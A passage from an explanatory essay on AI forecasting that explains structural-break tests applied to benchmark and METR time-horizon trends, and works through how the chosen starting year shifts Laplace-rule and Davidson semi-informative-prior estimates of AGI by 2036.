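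METR's time horizons may have the same fault. Epoch AI found that their growth sped up by 40% in October 2024 and treated this as consistent with the ECI. But METR also combines different kinds of test, with single-step tasks at the short end and software projects at the long end. A project involves many steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step can produce a large gain in the share of projects completed. Measured progress could therefore speed up when models move from one kind of task to the other, which the best models did at around this time. If so, the two measures agree because they share an artefact, and the time horizons add little support to the ECI result.

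The best reason to doubt that a fault in the index's scale alone explains the accelerations is that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. If the index were stretched above a certain score, every company's trend would steepen on reaching that score. OpenAI's trend steepened in 2024, when the record was in the 130s, but Anthropic's models passed through the same range between mid-2024 and early 2025 at their usual rate. A change in the scale that depended only on the date would have affected both companies at once.

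The reply is weaker against the objection that the benchmarks favour reasoning. If each company sped up when it began large-scale training for reasoning, and the index gives extra weight to reasoning, then the companies' trends would bend at different dates but for the same misleading reason. Epoch AI's comparison leaves this possible. The three measures that accelerated emphasise programming and mathematics, while a fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks that allow few attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that fourth measure, so it could have missed a change.

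The choice of unit matters most for distant forecasts. Two scales that rank the models in the same order give the same dates for when one past model overtook another. Their forecasts can still diverge as they extend beyond the data, because a straight line on one scale becomes a curve on the other. The slope since 2024 predicted the best score of June 2026 to within about a point, so the index is a good guide to benchmark results several months ahead. A forecast of AGI has to extend the line much further and also assume that general ability improves as fast as performance on the kinds of task in the benchmarks.

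## Testing whether a trend has changed speed

Forecasters who start a trend line in 2024 usually do so because growth seems to have sped up that year. With only a dozen or two models in the data, that apparent change could be noise. Statisticians call a lasting change in a trend a structural break and have standard tests for it. The right test depends mainly on whether the analyst chose the date of the possible break before looking at the data.

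### A date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the simplest test in 1960. The analyst names a date, fits one straight line to all the data, then fits separate lines to the data before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better by more than noise would explain. Let S be the sum of squared errors around the single line, S1 and S2 the sums around the two separate lines, n the number of data points and k the number of parameters in each line, which is two (a level and a slope). The Chow statistic is

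F = [(S − S1 − S2) / k] / [(S1 + S2) / (n − 2k)]

The top of the fraction is the improvement per extra parameter, and the bottom is an estimate of the noise.

Suppose there are 20 models, S is 12, and S1 and S2 add up to 8. Then F is (4/2) / (8/16), or 4.0. If the trend had never changed, noise would push F above 3.6 only 5% of the time. An analyst who had fixed the date in advance would therefore conclude that the trend had changed. The test does not show whether the level or the slope changed, because the two lines don't have to meet.

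The 5% figure assumes that errors are independent and equally large before and after the date. Both assumptions are doubtful for data on AI models, since successive models take the same tests and older models usually have less certain scores.

### Searching for the date

An analyst could have chosen September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, as the break date before seeing any later scores. More often, people propose a break in 2024 because they have seen the plot. They have already searched the record by eye for its sharpest bend, and noise alone will make any record bend somewhere. Running the Chow test at the 5% level on ten independent records with no break gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing ten dates in a single record gives a smaller chance, because the tests share most of their data, but it is still well above 5%.

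The Quandt–Andrews test corrects for the search. The analyst computes F at every possible date except those near the two ends of the record, then compares the largest value with a higher threshold. In a large sample, searching the middle 70% of the record for a change in two parameters raises the 5% threshold from 3.0 to about 5.9. The F of 4.0 in the example is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the date was fixed in advance.

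The published thresholds assume an explanatory variable without a trend, so they don't apply when that variable is time. An analyst can find the right threshold by simulating many series without a break, searching each one in the same way as the real data, and recording the largest F that arises by chance.

Bai and Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method finds the break dates that minimize the squared error, with a minimum number of points between breaks, and tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify including it. A forecaster who believes that progress sped up in 2024 and again in late 2025 needs a test of this kind. But dividing a record of 17 models into three periods leaves only five or six in each, which is very few for estimating a slope.

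### Segmented regression and BIC

Segmented regression estimates when the slope changed and by how much. It usually fits two lines that meet at the breakpoint τ:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ and b + c after it. The analyst tries many values of τ and keeps the one that gives the smallest squared error.

To decide whether the bend is worth having, analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every parameter:

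BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln(n)

Here S is the model's squared error and p is its number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. The related Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalizes each parameter by 2 instead of ln(n), so its penalty is smaller when there are eight or more data points.

In the example with 20 models, the penalty for each parameter is ln(20), or 3.0. Using two lines instead of one improves the first term of the formula by 8.1. If the analyst fixed the date of the break in advance, the two lines need two extra parameters, which add a penalty of 6.0, so they score better than the single line by 2.1. If the analyst searched for the date, it counts as a third extra parameter, and the single line scores better by 0.9. Even this penalty for the date may be too low, because when there is no break, the search can put the date wherever noise improves the fit most. Some statisticians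 therefore use heavier penalties for breakpoints.

In its December 2025 search of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI compared the two models by both criteria.

| Model of the 17 record-setting scores | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two connected segments | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The AIC scores imply that adding a bend to the straight line reduces its squared error by about 42%, which corresponds to an F statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. According to the standard tables, the 5% threshold would be 4.6 for a break date fixed in advance and roughly 9 for one chosen by searching the data. The evidence for a break therefore only narrowly exceeds the threshold that corrects for searching.

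Epoch AI also drew 2,000 new datasets at random from the 17 points, allowing repeats. Two segments scored better than one line on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. A reader pointed out that Epoch AI had originally fitted the two lines and then forced them to meet, which made the fit worse than it could have been. Fitting both lines at once moved the breakpoint by one day.

### Two segments in METR's time horizons

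A user of the online forum LessWrong ran a similar test on METR's time horizons to find out whether the faster growth since 2024 was a fluke. The test used the logarithms of the time horizons and included only models that had set a record. Two line segments had a lower BIC than a single line. The user then refitted both a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points, and two segments still did clearly better.

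One commenter objected that an extra parameter always improves the fit, since a forecaster can use it to match the last point exactly. The user replied that this was why they used BIC, which penalises extra parameters. The commenter answered that BIC is an arbitrary way to express a preference for simple models. They suggested stating the preference openly, for example as odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, then updating those odds based on how probable the data are under each model. This approach also accounts for the search for a break date, because the two-segment model's probability is spread over all possible break dates.

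For the capabilities index, Epoch AI's BIC scores imply that the data are about 5.7 times as probable with two segments as with one line. The probability of a break also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against a break would end at 1.4 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 59%, while someone who began with even odds would end at 85%.

Another commenter, who had worked on this kind of regression in the 1980s and 1990s, expected the breakpoint itself to be unstable and asked how much it moved when points were missing. The user's answer gave these percentiles:

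| Percentile of the resampled breakpoints | Decimal year | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | mid-May 2024 |

The middle half of the estimates spans only eleven weeks. The later half falls within about three weeks, while the earlier half is spread over 16 months. This analysis is therefore much more compatible with a break in 2023 than with one in September 2024.

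The true uncertainty is larger than these percentiles suggest, because each subsample keeps four fifths of the data. For a simple average, estimates from such subsamples vary only half as much as estimates from entirely new samples would. The exercise shows that the break doesn't depend on one or two models, but not what METR would have found with different tasks or different model releases.

The early date also makes the break harder to explain. Training on human feedback seemed an unlikely cause to the user because OpenAI had already used it for a model released in January 2022. It also seemed unlikely that several companies had kept a new technique secret. The remaining explanation was reasoning, but several models without it were already on the faster line. Commenters suggested that reinforcement learning on checkable problems had begun to improve coding before any company sold a reasoning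 model, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was the likely example.

The user later drew separate lines for reasoning models and other models, this time including models that hadn't set a record, and took the result as good evidence that reasoning was responsible. But developers may have expanded reinforcement learning at the same time, and the plot can't separate the effects of the two.

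Korenblit, a data science student, fitted two segments with a more complex statistical model that allows for errors in METR's human task times. The breakpoint again fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before. Korenblit then combined the two-segment and straight-line models, using the weights that best predicted held-out data. The two-segment model got 64% of the weight and the straight line got the rest. Korenblit noted that the two models fitted almost equally well and called the result "a lean, not a clear win". The estimated change in slope can therefore be large even when the evidence for any change is weak.

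### Few models, shared tasks and record-only data

The break tests assume that each model's error is independent. But the models METR tests all attempt the same tasks, so an error in measuring one task's length affects every model whose limit is near that length. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

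If those 14 tasks were easy for their length, several models in a row would score too high, and the trend would appear to bend when models reached that range. Dropping models at random would not reveal the problem, because the remaining models would share the same error.

Most of these analyses also use only the models that set a record when they came out. This keeps weaker and cheaper models from lowering the trend line, but it can distort the trend when companies progress at different speeds. Suppose company A is at 100 points and gains 8 a year, while company B is at 92 and gains 16 a year. B overtakes A after one year, and from then on the record rises twice as fast, although neither company has changed speed. The highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards, so a break test on records will sometimes find an acceleration even when no company has sped up.

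This may not matter to a forecaster who only wants to predict the record, because B's rate is the right one to extend, but it matters to one who takes the bend as evidence that a new method has sped up AI research. In the real data, nostalgebraist found that the companies' own trends seem to have changed, but at different dates, which a test on the combined record cannot show.

Records are also more likely than other scores to include good luck, and the amount of luck grows with the number of models released. If each score has a typical random error of 2 points, the best of two equally capable models scores 1.1 points above their true level on average, and the best of eight scores 2.8 points above it. Going from two releases in a period to eight would therefore raise the record by an average of 1.7 points without any progress, which is more than a month of growth on the capabilities index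 at the rate since 2024.

Uneven release dates cause a further problem because an ordinary fit gives every model the same weight. Most of the record-setting models before Epoch AI's breakpoint were released around early 2022, so they provide much evidence of the level of AI capability at that time but very little of how fast it was rising.

### Curves that look like breaks

A break test compares a bent line with a straight one, so it can detect a break where the trend is actually a smooth curve. For example, suppose an invented six-year record shows growth speeding up steadily from 1 doubling a year to 4, with no sudden change. Segmented regression puts a breakpoint in the middle and estimates that growth jumped there from 1.75 doublings a year to 3.25. The bent line has 94% less squared error than the best straight line and is never more than 0.4 doublings from the true curve.

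The two descriptions match over the past but give very different forecasts. The table shows how long after the end of the record each one reaches a target.

| Doublings to the target | One straight line | Two segments | Steady acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 20 | 8.0 years | 6.2 years | 4.0 years |
| 40 | 16.0 years | 12.3 years | 7.0 years |

Choosing between a break and a curve changes the date by about four months for the nearest target and by more than five years for the farthest, where it matters more than the choice between one line and two. If the trend is a curve, the starting year loses much of its meaning, because the trend speeds up every year and a straight line from any starting year will be too slow.

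METR's data are too noisy to distinguish curves this similar. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is about two doublings wide. If every model's error were that large and independent of the others, an analyst would need roughly 40 models spread over the record to tell the bent line from the curve with reasonable confidence.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches the same conclusion from METR's results on individual tasks. Its model estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together, then fits four shapes to the growth of ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off. On METR's newer measurements, all four predicted held-out results about equally well. But they gave very different average forecasts of when AI would reach a time horizon of 125 years, a level that some forecasters link to automated coding.

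| Shape of the trend in ability | Average date of a 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |

The S-shaped curve almost never reached the target. Forecasts from the straight line and the quadratic differ by 31 months for the 125-year horizon but only ten months for a one-month horizon. The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The data barely changed the estimate of that date from the initial assumption, so they contain almost no information about it.

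A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that the earlier models would not fit some of these curves. When the author added them, the data showed a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well, although the four shapes still scored about the same. This is some evidence for a break rather than gradual acceleration. However, the kink falls roughly where METR's newer measurements begin, so the change of tasks could explain part of it.

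Another LessWrong user compared a bent line, made of two straight segments, with a quadratic curve and a straight line, again on record-setting time horizons. The bent line had the best AIC, followed by the quadratic and then the straight line. The best breakpoint was March 2024 for horizons at 50% success and April 2024 for those at 80%. Epoch AI's December search had compared the bent line only with a straight one.

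### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted data that had not been used to fit them. A curve that fits noise will match past data well but forecast badly, so this kind of test needs no separate penalty for extra parameters.

The study used four measures of capability. The first two were the capabilities index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability that Epoch AI built from several problem sets, ranging from school competitions to the research-level FrontierMath. The fourth was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

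For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the following curves, where t is the time in years since the first data point.

| Curve | Formula | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new rate or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two segments if BIC prefers them | One change of rate |
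| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Constant percentage growth in the score |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches infinity at t₀ |

The time horizons in this table are logarithms, so the straight line means that the horizon itself grows exponentially. The exponential curve means that it grows much faster, with a doubling time that shrinks by a constant percentage each year.

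Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the early part of the record, using it to predict later scores, then adding one more observation and repeating the process. The first fitting window ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI measured the errors over several distances, from the next data point to a year ahead, but decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over six months.

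It also prepared each dataset in four ways to check for the problems with records and release dates. One version had only record-setting models, and another had all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record into a daily series. One held it flat until the next record, and the other drew a straight line between records, which keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

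Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the capabilities index, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts, possibly because developers have not focused on such tasks in training.

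Epoch AI tested how firm the ranking was by removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data for the daily series, and counting how often another curve overtook the winner. It included any curve that did so in at least 5% of cases among the best performers. On each of the three accelerating measures, several curves with increasing growth also did well, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but that it could not determine the new rate.

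This is better evidence of acceleration than a low BIC because the straight line was worse at forecasting as well as fitting. But the forecasts overlap heavily, so the many windows contain only a few independent tests. For example, a surprising model in early 2025 would count against the straight line in every window that ended in the six months before it. The windows also all come from about two years of data, and the ranking covers forecasts only six months ahead.

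The winning curve also relied partly on hindsight, since a forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn a line through reasoning models that didn't yet exist. Separating reasoning models from the older type is useful to someone forecasting now, but it changes what the starting year means. The forecaster starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024 and leaves out later models of the older type, such as GPT-4.5, instead of using every model released after a chosen date. Epoch AI warns that the division isn't exact, because developers began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

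### Open problems in mathematics

Some changes are large enough to detect without any of these methods. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 have been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in about six months of 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. In this wave, AI systems solved problems on their own or heavily assisted people. In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

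At the pace of the previous record year, six months would bring two solutions on average. If solutions arrived independently, the chance of 32 or more in that time would be less than one in 10^26. They aren't fully independent, since one breakthrough can settle several related problems. But even if the 32 came from only twelve separate breakthroughs, the chance of that many would be about one in 700,000. It would make no practical difference to correct for djbinder choosing the period after the wave had begun, or to start the comparison in 1992, 2012 or 2020.

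The count of solved problems is good evidence that the rate of solutions changed, but it doesn't show that AI's underlying ability sped up at the same moment. An open problem adds nothing to the count until it is completely solved. If many famous problems are similarly difficult for AI, systems whose ability rises at a constant rate will solve almost none of them for years and then a large number within months. The tests on capability indices and time horizons are weaker, but they measure partial progress, so they are more relevant to the slope that a forecaster extends.

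The new rate cannot serve as a trend line for long. At 64 problems a year, AI and mathematicians would solve the remaining 68 of the original 100 in about 13 months, unless those problems are much harder.

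## Forecasts that count the years without AGI

Some forecasters estimate the probability of AGI in the years ahead from the number of years researchers have tried to build it without success, rather than from a trend in compute, benchmark scores or time horizons. In this method, the starting year determines how many failed years to count. Forecasters who use it call the starting year the regime start-time.

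### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest version uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial, it assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1), and for n + m failures in a row it is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that m more years will fail after n have already failed, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that AGI arrives within the next m years is therefore

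m / (n + m + 1)

The table applies this to the ten years from the end of 2026, counting each year after the starting year as one failure.

| Starting year | Failed years | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Even chance of AGI by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 12% | 2097 |
| 2012 | 14 | 40% | 2041 |
| 2020 | 6 | 59% | 2033 |

A later starting year gives an earlier date, as it usually does with trend lines, but here it does so because the forecaster has fewer failures to count, regardless of growth. The rule gives even odds of success within the next n + 1 years, so starting one year later brings the even-odds date one year closer. Each further year without AGI makes that date two years later.

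The rule is far too optimistic at the start. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. By this rule, the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 should have been almost sure of AGI by 1966. The 59% in the table has the same fault, because a forecaster who began counting in 2020 would have given AGI a six in seven chance of arriving by the end of 2026.

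### Trials of any length

Laplace's rule also depends on how long a trial lasts. One-year trials give a 91% chance of success in the first decade, but two-year trials give 83% and one-month trials 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade and seen no earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of one in two and the second gave it one in eleven.

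Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with events that arrive at an unknown rate in continuous time. They choose a prior for this rate that is the same whether the forecaster measures time in days or years. When nothing has happened yet, this prior gives no usable answer, so they add one imaginary success. Cutting time into ever shorter trials leads to the same result. If each year contains k trials, Laplace's formula becomes km/(kn + km + 1), and as k grows the 1 stops mattering. The chance of success within m years is then

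m / (n + m)

For the ten years from the end of 2026, this gives 12.5% with a start in 1956, 42% with a start in 2012 and 62.5% with a start in 2020. The new rule makes the unit of time irrelevant, but the starting year has as large an effect as before. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. A count from 2020 bases a ten-year forecast on only six years of observation, and people would expect a project like AGI to take a long time.

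### Davidson's four inputs

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson keeps the repeated trials but does not assume a 50% chance of success in the first one. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much research and compute went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. He then asks how likely that person should think AGI is by the end of 2036. His definition of AGI also requires the system to cost no more than a person doing the same work.

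The answer depends on four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first trial, written as 1/N. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone tried.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures lower the forecaster's estimate. A smaller number means that each failure counts for more.
- The regime start-time is when the counting of failures begins.
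- The trial definition says what counts as one trial, such as a calendar year or a given percentage increase in compute.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

With one virtual success, multiplying the chances of failure over the next m trials and subtracting the result from one gives

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson prefers a first-trial probability of about 1/300 for a calendar year, which makes the formula m / (299 + n + m). In 2020, with 16 years left until the end of 2036, counting from 1956 gives 64 failures and a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%. Counting from 2012 gives eight failures and a probability of 16/323, or 5.0%.

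The next table shows that the starting year matters less when the first-trial probability is lower. The figures for 1956 and 2000 are Davidson's, and those for 2012 come from the same formula.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, start in 1956 | Start in 2000 | Start in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 43% | 64% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% | 22% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% | 13% |
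| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far, so removing 56 of the 64 failures removes most of the reason for doubt. A first-trial probability of 1/300 acts like 299 failures observed before the count starts, so removing 56 real failures reduces the total by only about 15%. A forecaster who uses 1/300 and starts in 1956 gets the same answers as one who uses Laplace's rule and starts in 1658.

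The starting year mainly limits how high the forecast can go. With one virtual success and yearly trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 can't exceed 20% if the count starts in 1956, or 44% if it starts in 2000, whatever the first-trial probability. A very low forecast depends on a different assumption. Davidson concludes that anyone who put the chance well below 5% must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

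The number of virtual successes matters less within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Davidson finds reasonable. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 years have passed without AGI. The chance for the next year falls to 1/200 with one virtual success and to 1/300 with half of one. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, which Davidson considers too small a response to a century of failure. Using half a virtual success also makes the starting year slightly more important. In that case, with the same first-trial probability, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.4% to about 10%.

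### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability has the largest effect on the forecast. To choose it, Davidson uses four reference classes, which are sets of past cases to compare with AGI.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative view, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
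| Other transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant. It includes 11 successful projects with a median completion time of 75 years, though a list of successes makes research look easier than it is. The second class is a check on the method. The probabilities would be too high if the same reasoning, applied to every ambitious technology of 2020, predicted a stream of world-changing inventions each decade. Davidson describes all four arguments as fairly weak and settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, a different choice of reference classes would greatly change the conclusions.

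The mathematical class has the best data, but its rate is no longer stable. The yearly chance that someone solves a given open conjecture was measured at 1/170 before the wave of AI solutions in 2026. A forecaster who takes a first-trial probability from a reference class must also choose which years of it to use, and that choice can affect the forecast even when the regime start-time has little effect.

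### When to start counting

The count of years without an event should start when the event first becomes appreciably likely. Someone estimating the chance of a nuclear war between two nuclear powers would start in 1949, when a second country tested a nuclear weapon, because earlier years without such a war are no evidence about the risk. Davidson similarly defines the regime start-time as a date before which failure to build AGI gives very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards.

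The report mainly counts from 1956, when AI became a research field. It also considers 1945, for the first digital computer, and 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy hardware capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is one estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. A forecaster who thinks AGI was out of reach before deep learning would start in about 2012, and one who thinks it required large language models would start in about 2020. Both choices depend on a judgement about which past years are comparable with the present.

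The principle also permits very early starting dates, since people have been trying to automate their work for thousands of years. Counting every year equally from 5000 BC gives a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036, almost regardless of the first-trial probability. But technology advanced very slowly in most of those years, so Davidson weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, with the average year since 1956 counting as one trial. The seven millennia before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, these added trials lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%.

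A forecaster who can't decide on a starting year can average over several. A simple average of the three Laplace forecasts for the decade from the end of 2026 is 37%. But the forecaster should give more weight to versions under which the lack of AGI is less surprising. Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 71 chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 when counting from 1956, 1 in 15 from 2012, and 1 in 7 from 2020. If all three versions begin with equal weight, the 2020 version ends up with 64% of the weight because it covers the fewest years without AGI, and the average rises to 50%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the lack of AGI isn't very surprising under any of the three versions, so the weights stay nearly equal and the average is 3%.

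### Counting research and compute

Calendar years are a crude unit because the field has grown enormously. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or as a 1% increase in the most compute used on a single AI system. The table shows how the forecast for 2036 changes with the trial definition, the first-trial probability and the starting year.

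| Trial definition | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

In the first two rows, the late start is 2000 and the other columns use 1956. Starting late adds three percentage points if the forecaster counts calendar years but ten if they count researcher-years. The difference comes from the number of trials. Davidson sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research, gets the same forecast under both definitions of a trial. The high estimate assumes that AI research grows by 16% a year, so each calendar year contains about 3.5 ordinary years of trials.

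The years from 1956 to 2020 then contain about 226 trials instead of 64, those from 2000 to 2020 contain about 71, and the 16 years to 2036 contain about 56. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the formula gives 56/(99 + 226 + 56), or 15%, for a 1956 start and 56/(99 + 71 + 56), or 25%, for a 2000 start. When the count starts in 1956, the real failures outnumber the 99 virtual ones, so including or dropping the real failures matters much more.

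In the compute row, the late start is a level of compute, about 10^21 FLOP, instead of the year 2000. Davidson reasons that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find its faults. At 10^15 operations a second, two weeks is roughly 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much in 2020, so very few trials had failed by then. The central and high figures in this row already give half their weight to this late start, so the step from 22% to 28% is not a clean comparison of an early start with a late one.

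One of the report's compute models shows the effect more clearly. It assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Because 10^41 FLOP is 20 tenfold increases above the late start, the chance of AGI within the next m tenfold increases, after n have passed without it, is m/(20 + n + m). By 2020, n was about 2.5. If spending on the largest run reaches $100 million by 2036 and computing becomes 100 times cheaper, m is 3.3 and the chance is 13%. If spending reaches $100 billion instead, m is 6.3 and the chance is 22%. The average is about 17%, and Davidson finds that an early start would reduce it to about 12%.

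The lower spending forecast has proved too low. It implies that the largest training run in 2036 will use about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but Grok 4 had already used an estimated 5 × 10^26 by July 2025. Nearly all the trials that this forecast spread over 16 years therefore took place in the first five, without producing AGI.

### The 2021 result

Davidson's overall estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. To get the 8% figure, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built, then adjusted the weights according to how likely AGI by 2020 was under each one.

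The starting year accounts for part of the gap between the low estimate of 1% and the high estimate of 18%. The low estimate uses only a 1956 start, the central one gives 15% of its weight to a late start, and the high one gives 80%. But the three estimates also use different first-trial probabilities, trial weights and growth forecasts, so changing the starting year alone would produce a much smaller gap.

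The 8% estimate is also out of date under the model's own assumptions. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%, because fewer years would remain and more trials would have failed. For the decade from the end of 2026, the simple version with yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance if the trials start in 1956, 3.1% if they start in 2012 and 3.2% if they start in 2020.

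These low numbers leave out everything that AI systems have learned to do. Davidson excluded that evidence on purpose, to find a starting point that other evidence could then raise or lower. Davidson accepts that the method is less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. Capability indices and time horizons are attempts to measure AI progress in this way, and they have improved a great deal since 2021. The more a forecaster trusts them, the less weight they should give to the count of failed years.

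### What a "first trial" means

No year or experiment was clearly the first trial in building AGI, and an attempt in 1957 had practically no chance of success. With most inventions, the chance probably stays near zero until the necessary materials and knowledge exist, and then rises. But in these formulas, the chance is highest in the first year and falls with every failure. Critics conclude that a constant but unknown chance per trial is the wrong model for a single invention that builds on earlier work.

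One of Davidson's three replies is to start the count later, for example in 1966, after researchers had had time to lay some foundations. Davidson admits that this helps only partly, because the real chance of AGI would have climbed gradually instead of jumping from zero.

Another reply is to model AGI as several independent parts that researchers must all complete. The yearly chance of success is tiny at first, rises for several decades and then slowly declines. If this model and the simple one give the same chance of AGI in the first century of research, their yearly chances are within a factor of two of each other after about 35 years. The gradual start moves some probability from the early decades to later ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 for the simple model, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred.

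The third reply is that the forecast doesn't need trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is equivalent to a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research and a 50% chance within 299. A forecaster can judge those statements directly, without deciding what the first trial was. This reply deals well with the complaint about meaning, but it doesn't show that the curve has the right shape. Davidson argues that other reasonable curves would change the result by less than a factor of two, but concedes that the argument is not conclusive.

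The factor of two applies only if forecasters don't know how many parts are left. Under Laplace's rule with a start in 1956, a single unfinished part had a 20% chance, as seen from 2020, of being completed by 2036. If forecasters knew that two independent parts remained, the chance of finishing both would be 4%, and for three it would be 0.8%. Knowing the number of parts would therefore change the forecast much more than moving the start to any year after 1956 does at a first-trial probability of 1/300, but it requires judging how far AI has come, which this kind of forecast is meant to avoid.

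## Which past is the right comparison

Statistical tests can show that AI progress sped up in 2024, but they can't determine whether a forecaster should extend the new rate, the old rate or an average of the two. The right choice depends on which part of the past the coming years will resemble. People disagree about this and defend starting points ranging from before the 1950s to 2025.

### The long view

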